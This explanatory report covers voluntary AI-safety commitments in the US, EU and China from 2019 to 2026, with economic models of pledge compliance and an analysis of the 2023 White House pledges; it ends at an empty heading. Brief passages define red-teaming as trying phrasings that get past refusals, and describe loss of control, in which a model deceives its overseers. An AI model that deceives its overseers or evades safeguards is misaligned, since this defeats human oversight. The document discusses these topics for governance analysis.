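# Voluntary commitments on frontier AI risk before binding regulation: the United States, the European Union and China

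## What counts as a non-binding commitment on AI?

A non-binding commitment on artificial intelligence (AI) is a public promise by a company or government about how it will build, test or release AI systems. Breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own. Governments have sought such promises mainly for the most capable AI models, for which they had few specific laws. In the United States, the White House collected signatures from leading developers in 2023 and again in 2026. The European Union published ethical guidelines in 2019 and then spent several years on a law, the AI Act, which now binds the developers of large models. China also published principles in 2019 but has had binding rules for some AI services since 2022.

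Lawyers class these promises as a form of soft law, as opposed to the "hard law" of statutes and regulations. *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Gary Marchant, defines soft law as instruments that "set forth substantive expectations but are not directly enforceable by government". This definition allows for indirect enforcement. A government that cannot fine a company for breaking a promise may still be able to refuse it a contract.

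There was already plenty of soft law on AI before anyone applied it to the most advanced models. In *Soft law 2.0*, researchers at Arizona State University counted 634 programmes published by the end of 2019. Recommendations and strategies made up 54% and principles 25%. Only 16 programmes were certification or other voluntary schemes, and 21 were partnerships. These two categories are probably the nearest to what governments later arranged with AI developers. Most soft law of that period was general advice, and governments only later came to rely on signed pledges and on agreements to hand over a model for testing.

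### The four forms

Governments, international organisations and expert panels write principles and guidance, which companies usually don't sign. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, issued AI principles in 2019 that have 47 adherents, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An expert group appointed by the European Commission wrote the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in the same year. Some companies, including Google and Deutsche Telekom, have also written principles for their own staff. Developers have not promised to follow the OECD's principles, so a developer that ignores them breaks no commitment. Principles matter more as a source for legislation. The AI Act takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD, and BIICL, a London institute for comparative law, traces the act's requirements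 on transparency and accountability to the EU's 2019 guidelines.

A pledge is a promise made by named companies. A government typically convenes them and publishes the text, and the companies or their executives sign. Sixteen companies eventually signed the White House commitments of 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures carry no penalties and often involve no monitoring. A company can decline to sign, sign and do nothing, carry out part of what it promised, or act in a way that no outsider can check.

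The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also a pledge ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord created no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The signatories agreed to outside audits of their safety controls, whereas the 2023 commitments had no monitoring mechanism. The audits can expose failures, but the accord gives nobody the power to punish a company for them.

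Codes of practice are longer and more detailed, and the EU's codes are backed by a statute. Independent experts drafted the EU's code for general-purpose AI models after consulting a range of interested parties, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. "General-purpose AI model" is the AI Act's term for a model that can do many tasks and that other firms can build into many products. The companies that supply such models choose whether to sign. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the act, and says that signatories that follow it have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. A signatory that departs from the code therefore loses a convenient way of showing compliance but must still obey the law.

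A document's title is a poor guide to its legal effect. The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, issued a "code of conduct" for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, and since February 2025 companies have been able to publish reports through the OECD on how far they follow it. No statute backs the G7 code, so its legal effect is closer to that of the OECD's principles than to that of the EU's code of practice.

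The last form is the testing agreement, in which a company gives a government body access to a model so that officials can examine it, on terms the two settle between them. In the United States, the government body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office previously called the US AI Safety Institute. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, according to *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026). In May 2026 the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had also made agreements, and the center reported that it had completed more than 40 assessments.

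The consequences of withdrawing from testing are harder to establish. Federal officials finalised a further testing framework in August 2026, but the White House had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot read its terms. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the scheme depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). If that is right, a company that refuses testing loses favour with the government, which may be trivial for some developers and very damaging for others.

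### Frontier AI, model weights and red-teaming

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change as developers release better ones. American officials have defined the term in several ways, and a model could meet one definition but not another. The companies that signed commitments in July 2023 made safety promises only for models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. For the companies that joined in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model. The following month President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), whose definition combined size (at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers inside a model) with dangerous abilities.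 Under President Trump's order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their skill in cyber operations.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to an input. Developers store them as computer files. Anyone who steals or otherwise obtains the files and has enough hardware can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and can often retrain it to remove its safeguards. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls model weights the most essential part of an AI system.

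Red-teaming is an attempt to make a model behave harmfully so that its developer can find the weaknesses first. A tester might try hundreds of phrasings of a request for weapons instructions to see if any gets past the model's refusals. Red teams may work for the developer or come from outside. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove there is none, since the next tester may be more skilled or luckier.

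The definitions in Executive Order 14110 give the clearest account of the dangers governments had in mind. A model could make it substantially easier for people without expertise to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It could enable powerful cyberattacks against many targets by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. It could also escape human control by deceiving its overseers, which is usually called loss of control.

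European lawmakers had much the same worries but called them "systemic risks", which the AI Act obliges developers to assess and reduce. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* lists easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control among these risks. The term can mislead readers because the 2026 International AI Safety Report uses it for the effects of widespread AI use on society and the economy, such as mass job losses. That report puts weapons under misuse and loss of control under malfunctions. This summary of the report comes from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning US think tank.

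### Why "binding" is a matter of degree

A legal text can bind one party and leave another free, as Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 does. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), several agencies "shall" create the classified test and design a "voluntary framework" with developers within 60 days. Developers may, but need not, ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The section also rules out reading it as authority for a mandatory licence or permit. A writer at Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed a permit system anyway, since the order invokes no existing statute that would allow one.

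A statute does not necessarily bind companies. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law in January 2021, but its instructions are for federal agencies, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026).

Some executive orders bind companies, but a binding text does not necessarily outlast a voluntary one. Executive Order 14110 put testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, the law firm Linklaters noted, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. The voluntary commitments of 2023 outlasted it because, as Wang and colleagues observed, nobody undid them.

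In the EU, a code of practice can be voluntary even when the obligations it covers are legally binding. A developer may decline to sign the code for general-purpose models but must still meet the AI Act's obligations, which have applied since 2 August 2025, the date given in the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers that supply the most advanced models, according to the Commission. In a passage quoted in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025), the Commission likewise says that adherence to its code on labelling AI-generated content is voluntary, but that the transparency requirements are legal obligations.

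A government can also make refusal costly without imposing any duty. Tillipman argues that federal purchasing can do this. An agency might accept bids only from companies that take part in the testing framework, or merely give those companies a better rating, which changes behaviour before anyone has announced a requirement. She points to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. It began as guidance to agencies and soon became a practical condition of selling to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. Her argument about AI testing is a forecast, though, and the precedents concern narrower technologies.

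The Center for American Progress makes the stronger claim that the American scheme is already voluntary "in name only". Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. This sequence fits the think tank's claim but does not prove that OpenAI agreed out of fear of similar treatment, since it already had its own reasons to cooperate with the government, a large customer. The two events also differ legally, because the export controls were mandatory, while OpenAI was free to refuse the request, even if refusing might have had consequences.

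### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

In the table, "binding" means a company could face legal consequences for ignoring the text. Laws and orders that bind only government agencies count as non-binding. The entries are a selection, and a dash means there is no entry for that year.

| Year | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | February: Executive Order 13859 (non-binding) | April: Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (non-binding) | June: Governance Principles for New Generation AI (non-binding) |
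| 2021 | January: National AI Initiative Act (non-binding) | April: AI Act proposed (non-binding) | September: Ethical Norms for New Generation AI (non-binding) |
| 2022 | October: Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (non-binding) | — | March: rules on recommendation algorithms take effect (binding) |
| 2023 | July: White House commitments (non-binding)<br>October: Executive Order 14110 (binding in part, until January 2025) | — | January: rules on synthetic media take effect (binding)<br>August: rules on generative AI services take effect (binding) |
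| 2024 | August: testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (non-binding) | August: AI Act enters into force (binding, in stages) | September: AI Safety Governance Framework (non-binding)<br>December: AI Safety Commitments (non-binding) |
| 2025 | January: Executive Order 14110 revoked | February: first AI Act prohibitions apply (binding)<br>July: general-purpose AI code (non-binding)<br>August: duties for general-purpose models apply (binding) | September: rules on labelling AI content take effect (binding) |
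| 2026 | January: California's frontier AI law takes effect (binding, one state)<br>June: Executive Order 14409 (non-binding)<br>June: export controls on two Anthropic models (binding)<br>September: White House Accord (non-binding) | August: fines for suppliers of general-purpose models become possible (binding) | — |

The period "before binding regulation" thus differs in length between the three places. In China it ended in March 2022 for one kind of service. In the EU it ended in February 2025, or in August 2025 for general-purpose models. The US federal government put some duties on developers in October 2023, withdrew them fifteen months later, and has passed no general law on frontier models since. California and New York have passed state laws on frontier models, the law firm Pillsbury noted in 2026.

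## Why did governments ask for promises before making rules?

Most of the American and European officials who asked AI companies for promises in 2023 also wanted laws. They took the promises first because passing laws was slow and the officials lacked some of the knowledge and legal powers they needed. The companies agreed partly because they hoped to avoid a stricter law. Economists have a model of this motive, which also shows when a company will sign a promise and then ignore it.

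### The governments' reasons

The most obvious reason was speed. On 31 May 2023 Margrethe Vestager, a vice president of the European Commission, told reporters that the AI Act would take effect in two and a half to three years "in the best of cases", which was "obviously way too late". She proposed that the EU and the United States draft a voluntary code within weeks, perhaps including watermarks and external audits, which companies could sign soon afterwards (Blenkinsop, 2023, *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks*, Reuters). The act's duties for general-purpose models began 26 months later, slightly sooner than she had forecast but still a long wait given how fast AI was changing.

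The Biden administration also presented the companies' pledges as a stopgap. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials called them "an important bridge to government action" and said the administration was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. The pledges were to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, according to *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

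Some of this speed was illusory. The promises about particular models did not apply to any already in use, although Biden said in July that the companies would act immediately. Critics at the time worried more about what would come next. Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, called the pledges "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding regulation (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC, a privacy group, wanted Congress and federal regulators to impose enforceable rules (2023).

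Officials also knew less about the technology than the companies did. In an October 2023 speech, published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (UK government, 2023), Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He pointed out that only the developers were testing AI for safety, and said that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He had already put £100 million into a taskforce and now announced an AI Safety Institute to examine new models. These points are a better argument for getting access to models, which companies had already given Britain voluntarily, than for trusting the companies' promises.

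Several academics replied the same day in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). Brent Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, thought Sunak was "overly bleak" about how little people understood. He said lawmakers had often set out values first and made technology conform to them, as the EU did with its 1995 data protection directive. The engineer Lionel Tarassenko wanted independent researchers to study data on how robotaxis go wrong, and said regulation might be necessary if the companies refused to share it. If he is right, governments can use a law to get the knowledge that Sunak wanted to have before legislating.

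China's rules on generative AI services had taken effect two months before Sunak spoke, so a government can evidently regulate a technology before fully understanding it, though it may do so badly. Mittelstadt's examples work best for privacy and discrimination, where lawmakers can specify the outcome they want. A rule against models that help people build biological weapons needs a test for that ability, and in 2023 governments had not agreed on one.

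In the United States, the president also lacked legal authority, though Biden found some in the Defense Production Act, which presidents use in emergencies such as wars and the COVID pandemic. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment* (2023), he said his October order would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them. He then described a narrower duty, which required companies to tell the government about large systems and share their test results. He added that Congress needed to act.

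American environmental officials were in a similar position in the 1990s. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) reports interviews with current and former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who said the agency typically turned to voluntary agreements where it had no statutory power to act. A lack of statutory power does not fully explain the choice for AI, because the Defense Production Act was already available when the administration chose promises in July 2023. The time it took to draft an order probably mattered too.

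Congress could have supplied the missing authority, but Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate. Biden said in July that managing AI's risks would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight" and that he would work with both parties to get them (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). When companies can see that a legislature is deadlocked, they have less reason to expect a law if their promises fail. In 1993 President Clinton dropped a proposed energy tax when it faced defeat in the Senate, then issued a climate plan that relied on voluntary programmes. Lyon and Maxwell quote the environmental campaigner Alden Meyer's complaint that the plan had "no prospect of hammers or sticks" if those programmes failed.

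Governments also feared losing ground to rivals, though they usually spoke of leadership. Biden wanted to make sure that America "leads the world in innovation". Sunak promised "a presumption to encourage it, not stifle it". The same wish was stronger under President Trump. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the September 2026 accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected to the self-policing. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) argued that the accord leaves companies free to decide how much oversight they get and of what kind.

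It is also unclear how much lenient rules at home help a company that sells abroad. Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management at Oxford, told the university that firms would rather comply with one global standard, and that everyone expected the EU's AI Act to set it. His point applies less to a market as large as the United States, because he was dismissing British regulation and expected American lawmakers to have a say. Vice President Harris hoped that other countries would follow America's lead, which is a reason to write rules early.

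Promises can also serve as trials for later laws. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites several people who valued the 2023 pledges partly because policymakers could see prototypes of possible policies in action. Wang and colleagues also note that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting the same goal. Officials emphasized this less in public, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the 2026 accord into binding regulation. A trial is only useful if someone records the results, and Grant Fergusson of EPIC told Transformer that outsiders did not know what companies tested for or found when they red-teamed their models.

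### The companies' reasons

Signing a voluntary commitment is good publicity for a company. At the White House in September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology, Open Magazine reported. Companies in older industries had the same motive. In *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, Delmas and Terlaak (2017) write that firms use these agreements to advertise their responsible behaviour to customers, reduce the burden of regulation and develop new skills before their competitors do.

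Companies also gained some influence over what governments did next. Four chief executives met Biden and Harris in May 2023, and the White House held a second meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice president of public policy, later said the commitments had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers in Washington and governments elsewhere. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz thought this kind of access was dangerous. She thought technology executives could provide input but should not dominate the conversation, because their conflicts of interest "run too deep".

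A shared text could also spare developers from meeting different rules in every country. The White House consulted 20 governments on its commitments, including Japan, the UK, Kenya and Brazil. Vestager intended the transatlantic code to go to G7 leaders as a joint proposal, according to Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023). But a pledge in Washington did not excuse anyone from the EU's AI Act.

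Lastly, a company may sign to head off stricter regulation. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported that Trump and the companies agreed to the 2026 accord while calls for tighter controls were growing. Companies are unlikely to admit to this motive, so the best way to study it is with a theory of when it would make sense.

### A model of signing under threat

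The theory comes from the economics of pollution. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator and a polluter negotiating an agreement, with legislation a possibility if they fail. In a simplified version, let C be the cost to a company of a mandatory rule, p the chance of that rule if the company refuses to sign, q the chance if it signs, and V the cost of keeping the pledge.

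A company that refuses expects to pay pC. A company that signs and keeps its word pays V for certain and also expects to pay qC, because the rule may come anyway. Signing is therefore worthwhile if

V ≤ (p − q)C.

Suppose a binding rule would cost a company 100, and signing a voluntary pledge cuts the chance of that rule from 0.3 to 0.1. The company's expected cost is 30 if it refuses and 10 plus the cost of the pledge if it signs, so it accepts any pledge that costs up to 20.

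| Chance of a rule without a pledge (p) | Chance with a pledge (q) | Costliest pledge a company accepts, if C = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Firms tend to promise more when the threat of legislation is more serious. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found that raising the probability of legislation generally raises how much pollution a firm agrees to cut. If that probability is high enough, the agreed cut can reach the best level for society, though it may not.

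As p falls towards zero, the company will agree only to things that cost it nothing, such as continuing what it already does. It may agree to more if the government offers something in return. Lyon and Maxwell found no serious regulatory threat behind the American climate programmes, which companies joined for modest benefits such as free software and technical advice. Innes and Sam (2008) describe a later scheme that rewarded participants with less frequent reporting and more flexible permits. If such benefits are worth 5 to a company, it will accept a pledge costing up to 5 even with no threat, so its signature is poor evidence that it fears legislation.

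The Biden administration told companies that it wanted a law whether or not they signed, which is the situation in the last row of the table. If companies believed this, signing did not reduce the threat of a law, so the threat gave them no reason to accept a costly pledge. They could still have had a reason to sign if cooperating let them influence the rule. If cooperation reduces the cost of the eventual rule from 100 to 60 and the chance of a rule stays at 30%, the expected cost falls from 30 to 18, which makes a pledge costing up to 12 worthwhile.

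In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), the threat of a law comes from the public. Citizens must spend time and money to campaign for a law, and companies can restrain themselves just enough that a campaign isn't worth the effort. If a law is worth 30 to the public and campaigning for it costs 10, companies can prevent the campaign by voluntarily providing protection worth 21, because a law would then add only 9. The public gets less protection than the law would have given, but it also saves the cost of campaigning.

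### Signing without performing

In the model so far, companies keep the agreements they sign. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, dropped that assumption because almost no environmental agreement was legally binding. If a company breaks its promise, the regulator can only ask the legislature for a law, which arrives later. The company therefore compares the cost of keeping its promise today with the discounted cost of a future law and of lobbying against it.

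Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and lobbying would cost it another 10. A patient company that values future costs at 90% of present ones will keep any pledge that costs up to 99, which is 90% of the combined 110. An impatient company that values them at 50% will keep one that costs up to 55. If the pledge costs 60, the impatient company may sign it only to postpone the law, with no intention of complying. AI developers have some reason to be impatient, since a two-year delay can cover several generations of models.

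Weak monitoring has a similar effect. Suppose that in the simple model the government notices a broken promise with probability d, and the chance of a rule then rises from q back to p. The company now keeps its pledge only if V ≤ d(p − q)C. With the original numbers and d = 0.25, the most it will spend to keep a pledge drops from 20 to 5. If a pledge costs 12 to keep, the company does best to sign and do nothing, which costs it 15 on average, compared with 22 for signing and keeping the pledge and 30 for refusing to sign.

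In this example, a company would sign even a ruinously expensive pledge because it does not plan to carry it out. Real companies may keep promises for other reasons, including the beliefs of their staff. The lack of any monitoring mechanism makes it harder to determine whether the 2023 signatories kept theirs.

A regulator would never need a non-binding agreement if the legislature always passed ideal laws, but lobbying weakens laws too. In *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, the published version of the 2004 paper, Glachant found that agreements can work better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side heavily discounts the future. In the 2004 version, agreements did better with low discounting and a Congress that largely resists lobbying, so the exact condition depends on the model's design.

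### Where AI departs from the model

The simple model has one company facing one legislature, but leading AI developers face several legislatures. A pledge to the White House could do little to stop the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed two years earlier. There are also several developers, and a company that refuses to sign still benefits if other companies' promises avert a law. Segerson and Miceli found that such free-riding can make an agreement less likely. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that a subgroup of firms still has an incentive to take part when a whole industry is threatened with a tax. The seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 could have been such a subgroup, though reputation explains their signatures equally well.

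The model also treats the costs and probabilities as known. Nobody in 2023 could put a figure on C, because Congress had no agreed bill on frontier AI. Keeping a promise might even save a company money. The 2023 signatories agreed to guard their unreleased model weights as "core intellectual property", which a sensible company would want to do anyway.

Perhaps the biggest difference is that compliance with AI pledges is harder to measure. A regulator can measure a factory's emissions and compare them with a target. Red-teaming has no comparable unit, so a company that runs a few superficial tests can claim to have kept a promise to test. This makes d low for many AI pledges, and the model predicts that companies will often sign such pledges without carrying them out unless outsiders check.

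### The shadow of hierarchy and soft law

Political scientists similarly say that self-regulation works in the "shadow of hierarchy", where hierarchy means the state's power to impose a decision. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) studied environmental self-regulation by European industry and asked whether voluntary agreements need this shadow both to come about and to be effective. They note that politicians increasingly rely on private actors in technical fields because those actors know more, so Sunak's problem was not new. This reliance also weakens the threat of state action, since officials who depend on companies for information will find it harder to judge when to intervene. In 2023 the threat was stronger in Brussels, where a bill was already going through the legislature, than in Washington.

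Legal scholars have paid more attention to what can replace the threat of legislation. Gary Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, who did the Arizona State count of soft-law programmes, see much the same advantages in soft law as officials did in 2023: governments can adopt and revise it quickly, try several approaches at once and apply it across borders. They consider weak enforcement its main defect and look for indirect remedies. For example, an insurer could require a company to follow a code before covering it, or a research funder could make compliance a condition of a grant.

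Indirect enforcement matters in the model because it does not depend on a legislature. The company signed the pledge that costs 12 and ignored it when it had a one-in-four chance of being caught. If a company caught breaking its word also loses government contracts worth 40, the expected penalty for a breach rises from 5 to 15. That is more than the pledge costs, so the company keeps its promise even though the chance of a new law has not changed.

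## What did the White House ask AI companies to promise?

The White House has collected two sets of promises from AI developers. In 2023 the companies made eight commitments, some of them quite detailed, but nobody undertook to check whether the companies kept them. Under the accord of September 2026, auditors and directors do the checking, but the signatories wrote down very little that is precise enough to check. The government had issued two pieces of voluntary guidance before either set of promises.

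### The guidance that came first

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. The blueprint lists five protections for people affected by automated systems. The systems should be safe and effective, and they should not discriminate. People should have some control over their data. They should know when an organisation is using such a system on them and why it reached its result, and they should usually be able to ask for a human instead.

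The Blueprint is mostly about software used for tasks such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. It came out the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it says little about the risk that a chatbot might help someone make a biological weapon. The White House office that published it had no power to regulate companies. Federal agencies were also free to ignore the Blueprint, which stated at the front that it was "non-binding" and was not government policy.

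In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards, published the AI Risk Management Framework. The framework divides the work of finding and handling risks into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Under "govern", a company that wants a language model to answer patients' questions decides who is responsible for the system, what its policies are and how much risk it will accept. Under "map", staff describe who will use the system, what could go wrong and who would be harmed. They might realise that some patients will consult the chatbot when they should call an ambulance. Under "measure", they test for these risks, for example by counting how often the model misses the symptoms of a heart attack. NIST recommends involving assessors who did not build the system. Under "manage", the company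 acts on the results by reducing a risk, passing it to someone else (such as an insurer), avoiding it by dropping the product, or accepting it. The company is meant to repeat all this as the system changes, and "govern" applies throughout the other three.

The framework is voluntary because Congress required it to be, in the 2020 act on AI research. NIST also chose not to say how much risk is too much. If the company in the example accepts missing one heart attack in twenty, it has still followed the method. NIST does advise organisations to stop developing or using a system that poses catastrophic risks until they can manage them, but each organisation decides whether its own system poses such risks.

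Both documents addressed everyone who builds or uses AI, which made it hard to hold anyone in particular to them. In 2023, by contrast, individual companies made pledges under their own names.

### How the 2023 commitments came about

In May 2023 Biden and Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for what they were building. Biden met researchers in San Francisco in June, and Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July, according to the fact sheet the White House issued with the commitments. On 21 July seven companies made their promises: the four from the May meeting, plus Amazon, Meta and Inflection, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi.

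Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their businesses varied. Nvidia mainly sells chips, Scale AI supplied other developers with training data, and Stability AI was best known for image models whose weights anyone could download. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, a month after it announced its own generative AI features.

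The companies differed so much that the same promise could require a lot of one and almost nothing of another. Guarding unreleased model weights matters more to a company like Anthropic, which keeps its weights secret, than to one that intends to publish them.

### The eight commitments

The White House grouped the commitments under safety, security and trust. Most readers probably saw only the fact sheet, which summarises each commitment in a sentence or two. In several places, the full text commits the companies to less than the fact sheet suggests.

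Red-teaming gets the most detail. The companies committed to internal and external red-teaming of their models "in areas including misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns". They would draw on independent experts and do this for all major public releases of the models in scope. They also agreed to give "significant attention" to five matters:

- whether a model makes it easier to develop or obtain biological, chemical or radiological weapons
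- whether it helps people find and exploit software flaws
- what it can do when connected to other tools, including control of physical systems
- whether it can copy itself
- bias and discrimination.

An outsider can check whether a company's published tests cover all five. But the text sets no minimum amount of testing and no result that would require a company to withhold a model. A developer could find that its model gives real help to someone planning a poisoning, release it anyway and still have kept the promise as written. The White House put this commitment under the heading "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public", but the companies never promised that their products would be safe before release.

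The commitment on information sharing is looser. The companies would "work toward" sharing what they learn about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Its one concrete step is to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards such as the NIST framework. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum five days after the July ceremony. Anyone can verify that a company belongs to a forum, but not whether it shares anything useful with the other members.

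To protect unreleased model weights, the companies promised to limit access to staff who need it for their jobs, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store and use the weights in "an appropriately secure environment". These are recognised security measures, but "appropriately" does not specify whether the defences should stop a careless employee or a foreign intelligence service, and the text gives outsiders no way to inspect them. The commitment also does not discourage companies from publishing weights deliberately, as Meta had done with Llama 2 three days before the ceremony.

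The promise to reward outsiders who report weaknesses is the easiest to check, because a company either offers a bounty, contest or prize for finding unsafe behaviour in its models or it doesn't. However, the text also lets companies comply more easily by adding AI systems to their existing bug bounty programmes. These programmes have traditionally paid for ordinary software flaws, such as a bug that exposes customers' passwords, so a researcher who persuades a chatbot to give out weapons instructions might get nothing.

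The watermarking promise is the clearest example of how the full text differs from the fact sheet. According to the fact sheet, companies would develop ways "to ensure that users know when content is AI generated". The full text covers only audio and visual content, so an essay or a fake news article from a chatbot needs no mark. It also excludes the default voices of AI assistants and content that people can readily tell from reality. The mark should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user, and the company should provide a tool for checking whether its system made a particular item. The duty applies only to systems that a company introduces after it has developed the watermark, and there is no deadline for developing one, so a company that never finishes its watermark has no duty to use one.

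The companies also agreed to publish a report on every "significant" new public release in scope. Each report should cover the safety evaluations, important limits on performance, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Readers can check a report against that list. The main exception is that companies need to disclose tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as is "responsible". This is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen could help someone do harm, but it also gives companies a respectable excuse for leaving out embarrassing results.

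The remaining two commitments are too vague to break. In one, the companies promise to prioritise research on the risks AI poses to society, and "commit generally" to empowering their safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children. A company could claim to be doing this if it employed one privacy researcher. The other is mostly a promise to build more AI products, which the companies wanted to do anyway. They would develop frontier AI to help with "society's greatest challenges", such as climate change and the early detection of cancer, and would support the training of students and workers.

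Even the detailed commitments cover what a company does (test, store, report) and rarely specify how safe the model has to be. The White House may have had little choice, since the companies described safety evaluation as an open area of scientific inquiry in the text.

### Which models, and for how long?

The July text limits the commitments that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. This limit applies to the five commitments on red-teaming, model weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports, so the companies made these promises only about models that did not yet exist. The other three commitments have no such limit but are less specific.

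"Current" could refer to July 2023 or to the day a model is released. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold is fixed, and any model that overtakes GPT-4 is in scope. If it refers to the release date, only a model that beats every rival on that day is in scope, and hardly any would. The list of named models makes the July 2023 reading more natural. "Overall more powerful" is also hard to apply to a model that writes better code than GPT-4 but worse French.

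Even if the threshold is read as fixed, the commitments did not cover some capable models. When Inflection released Inflection-2.5 in March 2024, it advertised performance close to GPT-4's. By the company's own account, the model fell just short of the threshold, so the July text did not commit Inflection to red-team it or report on it.

Under the July threshold, the five specific commitments would have covered almost none of the September signatories' models, since most of these companies had nothing near GPT-4. The revised clause used each company's own best model as the threshold, so IBM's next flagship would count even if it was much weaker than GPT-4. A new Cohere model could therefore be covered while an equally capable one from Meta was not. The clause still left out smaller, cheaper versions below a company's flagship, although those may reach more users.

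The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues, but the text does not specify whose regulations would count. The EU's duties for general-purpose models overlap with several of the commitments, particularly those on testing and security, so a company could argue that it is no longer bound by those promises. An American official could reply that the White House meant American regulations. On that reading, Executive Order 14110 might have suspended a few of the promises while it was in force. The text has no procedure for settling such a dispute or for letting a company withdraw.

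### The accord of September 2026

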